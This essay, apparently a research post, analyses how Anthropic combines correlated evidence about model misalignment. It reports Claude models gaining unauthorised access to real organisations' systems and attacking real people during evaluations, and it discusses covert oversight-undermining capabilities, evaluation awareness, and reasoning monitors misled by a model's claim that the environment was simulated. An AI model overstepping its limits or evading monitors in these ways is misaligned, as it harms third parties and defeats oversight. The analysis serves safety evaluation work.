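A correlation of only 0.2 makes the probability eight times as high as it would be under independence. The correction is exact only for equally informative Gaussian scores. Arguments about training don't meet that condition, so these figures are a rough guide.

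### Which lines share a source

A correlation of 0.5 between two arguments is hard to interpret in practice, so it is easier to ask what could make all four lines of evidence reassuring even though the model is misaligned. Anthropic suggests *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without being caught. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary by thezvi (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

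Suppose that 10% of misaligned models have strong covert capabilities, and that these models make every line look reassuring. Suppose that for the other 90%, each line independently looks reassuring one time in six. If aligned models always look reassuring, each line by itself still has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, because

0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.25

But the probability that all four lines look reassuring for a misaligned model is

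0.10 + 0.90 × (1/6)⁴ = 0.101

That lowers the probability of misalignment from the prior of 10% to 1.1%, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. Nearly all of the remaining probability comes from models with covert capabilities, so a fifth line of evidence with the same weakness would leave it at 1.1%. If only 1% of misaligned models had such capabilities, and each line still had a ratio of 1/4, the result would be 0.15%.

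Some of the lines of evidence share other sources too. Anthropic judges earlier models largely by the same kinds of tests and monitoring it uses on new ones, so if these overlook some type of misalignment in one, they will probably overlook it in the other. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models look more independent, since the researchers know what they trained the models to do. However, those experiments mostly cover misalignment that people introduced on purpose, and a model might acquire a subtler kind by accident.

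Claude models also supply part of the evidence about Claude models. Opus 4.5 scored the training environments for the February report, and a Claude Mythos model did so for the August one. Older Claude models monitor much of the company's internal use of newer ones. If Claude models tend to excuse the same kind of behaviour, that could distort the evidence about training, earlier models and current models alike.

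thezvi describes a further link, between training and the assessment. Developers know what they are going to measure, so they are likely to train for it, even if they keep the test scenarios themselves out of the training data. Anthropic included a review by Claude in the August report, and thezvi notes that Claude raised this concern as well. thezvi is also sceptical that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment, since it would do so much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The miss rate depends on how such a model would behave, so an experiment showing that awareness has little effect on a harmless model doesn't settle the matter.

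### Priors counted as evidence

Three of the four lines are context evidence: earlier models, adversarial training experiments and the training process. An evaluator could know about all three before testing the new model. In February, Anthropic put very similar arguments under the heading "Prior expectations".

Context evidence can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, as long as the starting probability does not already include it. But someone who suggests a starting probability of 10% for a new Claude model has probably based that figure on earlier Claude models and how Anthropic trains them. Multiplying by the likelihood ratios for that evidence would then count it twice.

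If the 10% prior already includes all three lines of context evidence, only the assessment is left to update on, and the probability is 2.7%. If the prior includes none of them and all four lines are independent, the probability is 0.04%. The same four findings can therefore lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than 60, depending on which evidence the evaluator had already counted in the prior.

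### The incidents and the new rating

Shortly before the August report, Anthropic learned that some of its models had done real damage during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A few days later, UK AISI reported the separate incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people.

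Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic then raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose the higher one because it had become less certain. thezvi adds that the overall rating couldn't have been below "low" anyway, because Anthropic had rated one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low.

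Anthropic raised the rating while maintaining that its arguments support the old one. The incidents were not strong evidence of a hidden goal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. This looks more like context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic had conceded in February that its case against that kind of misalignment was weaker.

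However, the incidents were evidence about the miss rate. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company also found some that its first scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It had happened before the February report on that same model and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The argument from earlier models assumes that people would notice warning signs, so the late discovery weakens that argument as well as the assessment.

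The calculation for covert capabilities also applies to any blind spot that all four lines of evidence share, such as a type of situation that nobody thought to test or monitor. If the incidents led an evaluator to think that such a blind spot would hide 10% of misaligned models rather than 1%, the evaluator's estimated probability of misalignment would rise from 0.15% to 1.1%. So an evaluator could reasonably become more worried about hidden misalignment because of these incidents, even though the models hid nothing in them.

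The rating also came before Anthropic reviewed the transcripts from UK AISI's tests. Its October review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

### When the cues share a mistake

The September assessment contains a clear example of a shared error. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this claim mainly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that this evidence did not justify such a strong claim.

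Anthropic changed its assessment after adding other kinds of evidence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, but did make it more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the proof that the environment was real was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Readings of the model's activations weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than its statements implied.

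The edited reruns are especially informative because they don't depend on the model's own account of its beliefs. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they missed the incident in the Mythos 5 transcript because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An evaluator who counted the model's explanation and the monitors' verdict as two cues would have counted the same mistake twice. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour, so the error did not affect every safeguard.

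### The case for explicit numbers

If Anthropic gave numbers, readers could see how much dependence it is assuming. In the illustration, independence gives 0.04% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.2%. Many people would call both "very low", so readers given only that label would miss a difference that could change a decision.

Anthropic's ratings also lack strict definitions, as thezvi notes. In June, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary described the alignment risk as "low" while a later section described it as "very low". The mismatch was probably a slip, but someone who read only the summary could not have noticed it. Less than two months later, Anthropic made the opposite change, from "very low" to "low", because its estimate of the risk had increased.

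Numbers can also help readers see where evaluators disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

In one of Anthropic's simulated replications, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing only after stating that the environment was simulated. To judge whether this drop is evidence of better training, people on each side of the question would have to estimate how likely the same drop would be if only the models' awareness of being in a simulation had changed. If one side estimated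 10% and the other 70%, it would be clear where they disagreed and what experiment might help.

### The case for verbal judgement

The best argument against using numbers is that nobody has the data to choose them well. Researchers have no collection of models that became severely misaligned by accident, so they can't measure how often the four lines of evidence would fail to reveal such a model. The audit caught all three models trained as saboteurs, but three are far too few to establish a low miss rate. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the August report's formula, which defines risk as the sum of probabilities multiplied by harms. The formula is true by definition, but it is of little use to someone who can't measure the probabilities and harms.

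A figure such as 0.04% can also discourage scrutiny because it looks like a measurement. People who multiply likelihood ratios may assume independence without noticing, because it makes the calculation simplest. An expert who says "very unlikely" may be more accurate.

Verbal judgement can also allow informally for dependence between pieces of evidence. METR did this when Anthropic told it privately about methodological problems in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The problems meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide sabotage, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems. A formula with fixed likelihood ratios would have included only the first adjustment. Anthropic made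 a similar judgement when it decided to raise its rating.

Readers can't check an informal allowance for shared errors, so they can't tell whether Anthropic's "very unlikely" includes a large discount or almost none. Outside review only partly solves this problem. For the February report, METR used its own measurements of Claude models and put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. A review based only on the report can expose weak reasoning, but it adds no new measurements of the model and will carry over any mistakes in the evidence.

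A developer could keep the verbal verdict and add a few rough numbers. It could state its prior probability of misalignment, say which evidence that prior already includes, and give a range for the probability that a misaligned model would have produced all the remaining evidence. With a prior of 10% and a range of 1% to 30%, the probability of misalignment would be between 0.1% and 3.2%, assuming that an aligned model would certainly have produced the same evidence. The developer would not need a likelihood ratio for every line of evidence or a correlation for every pair. Most of the argument would then be about what could make all the lines of evidence fail together.
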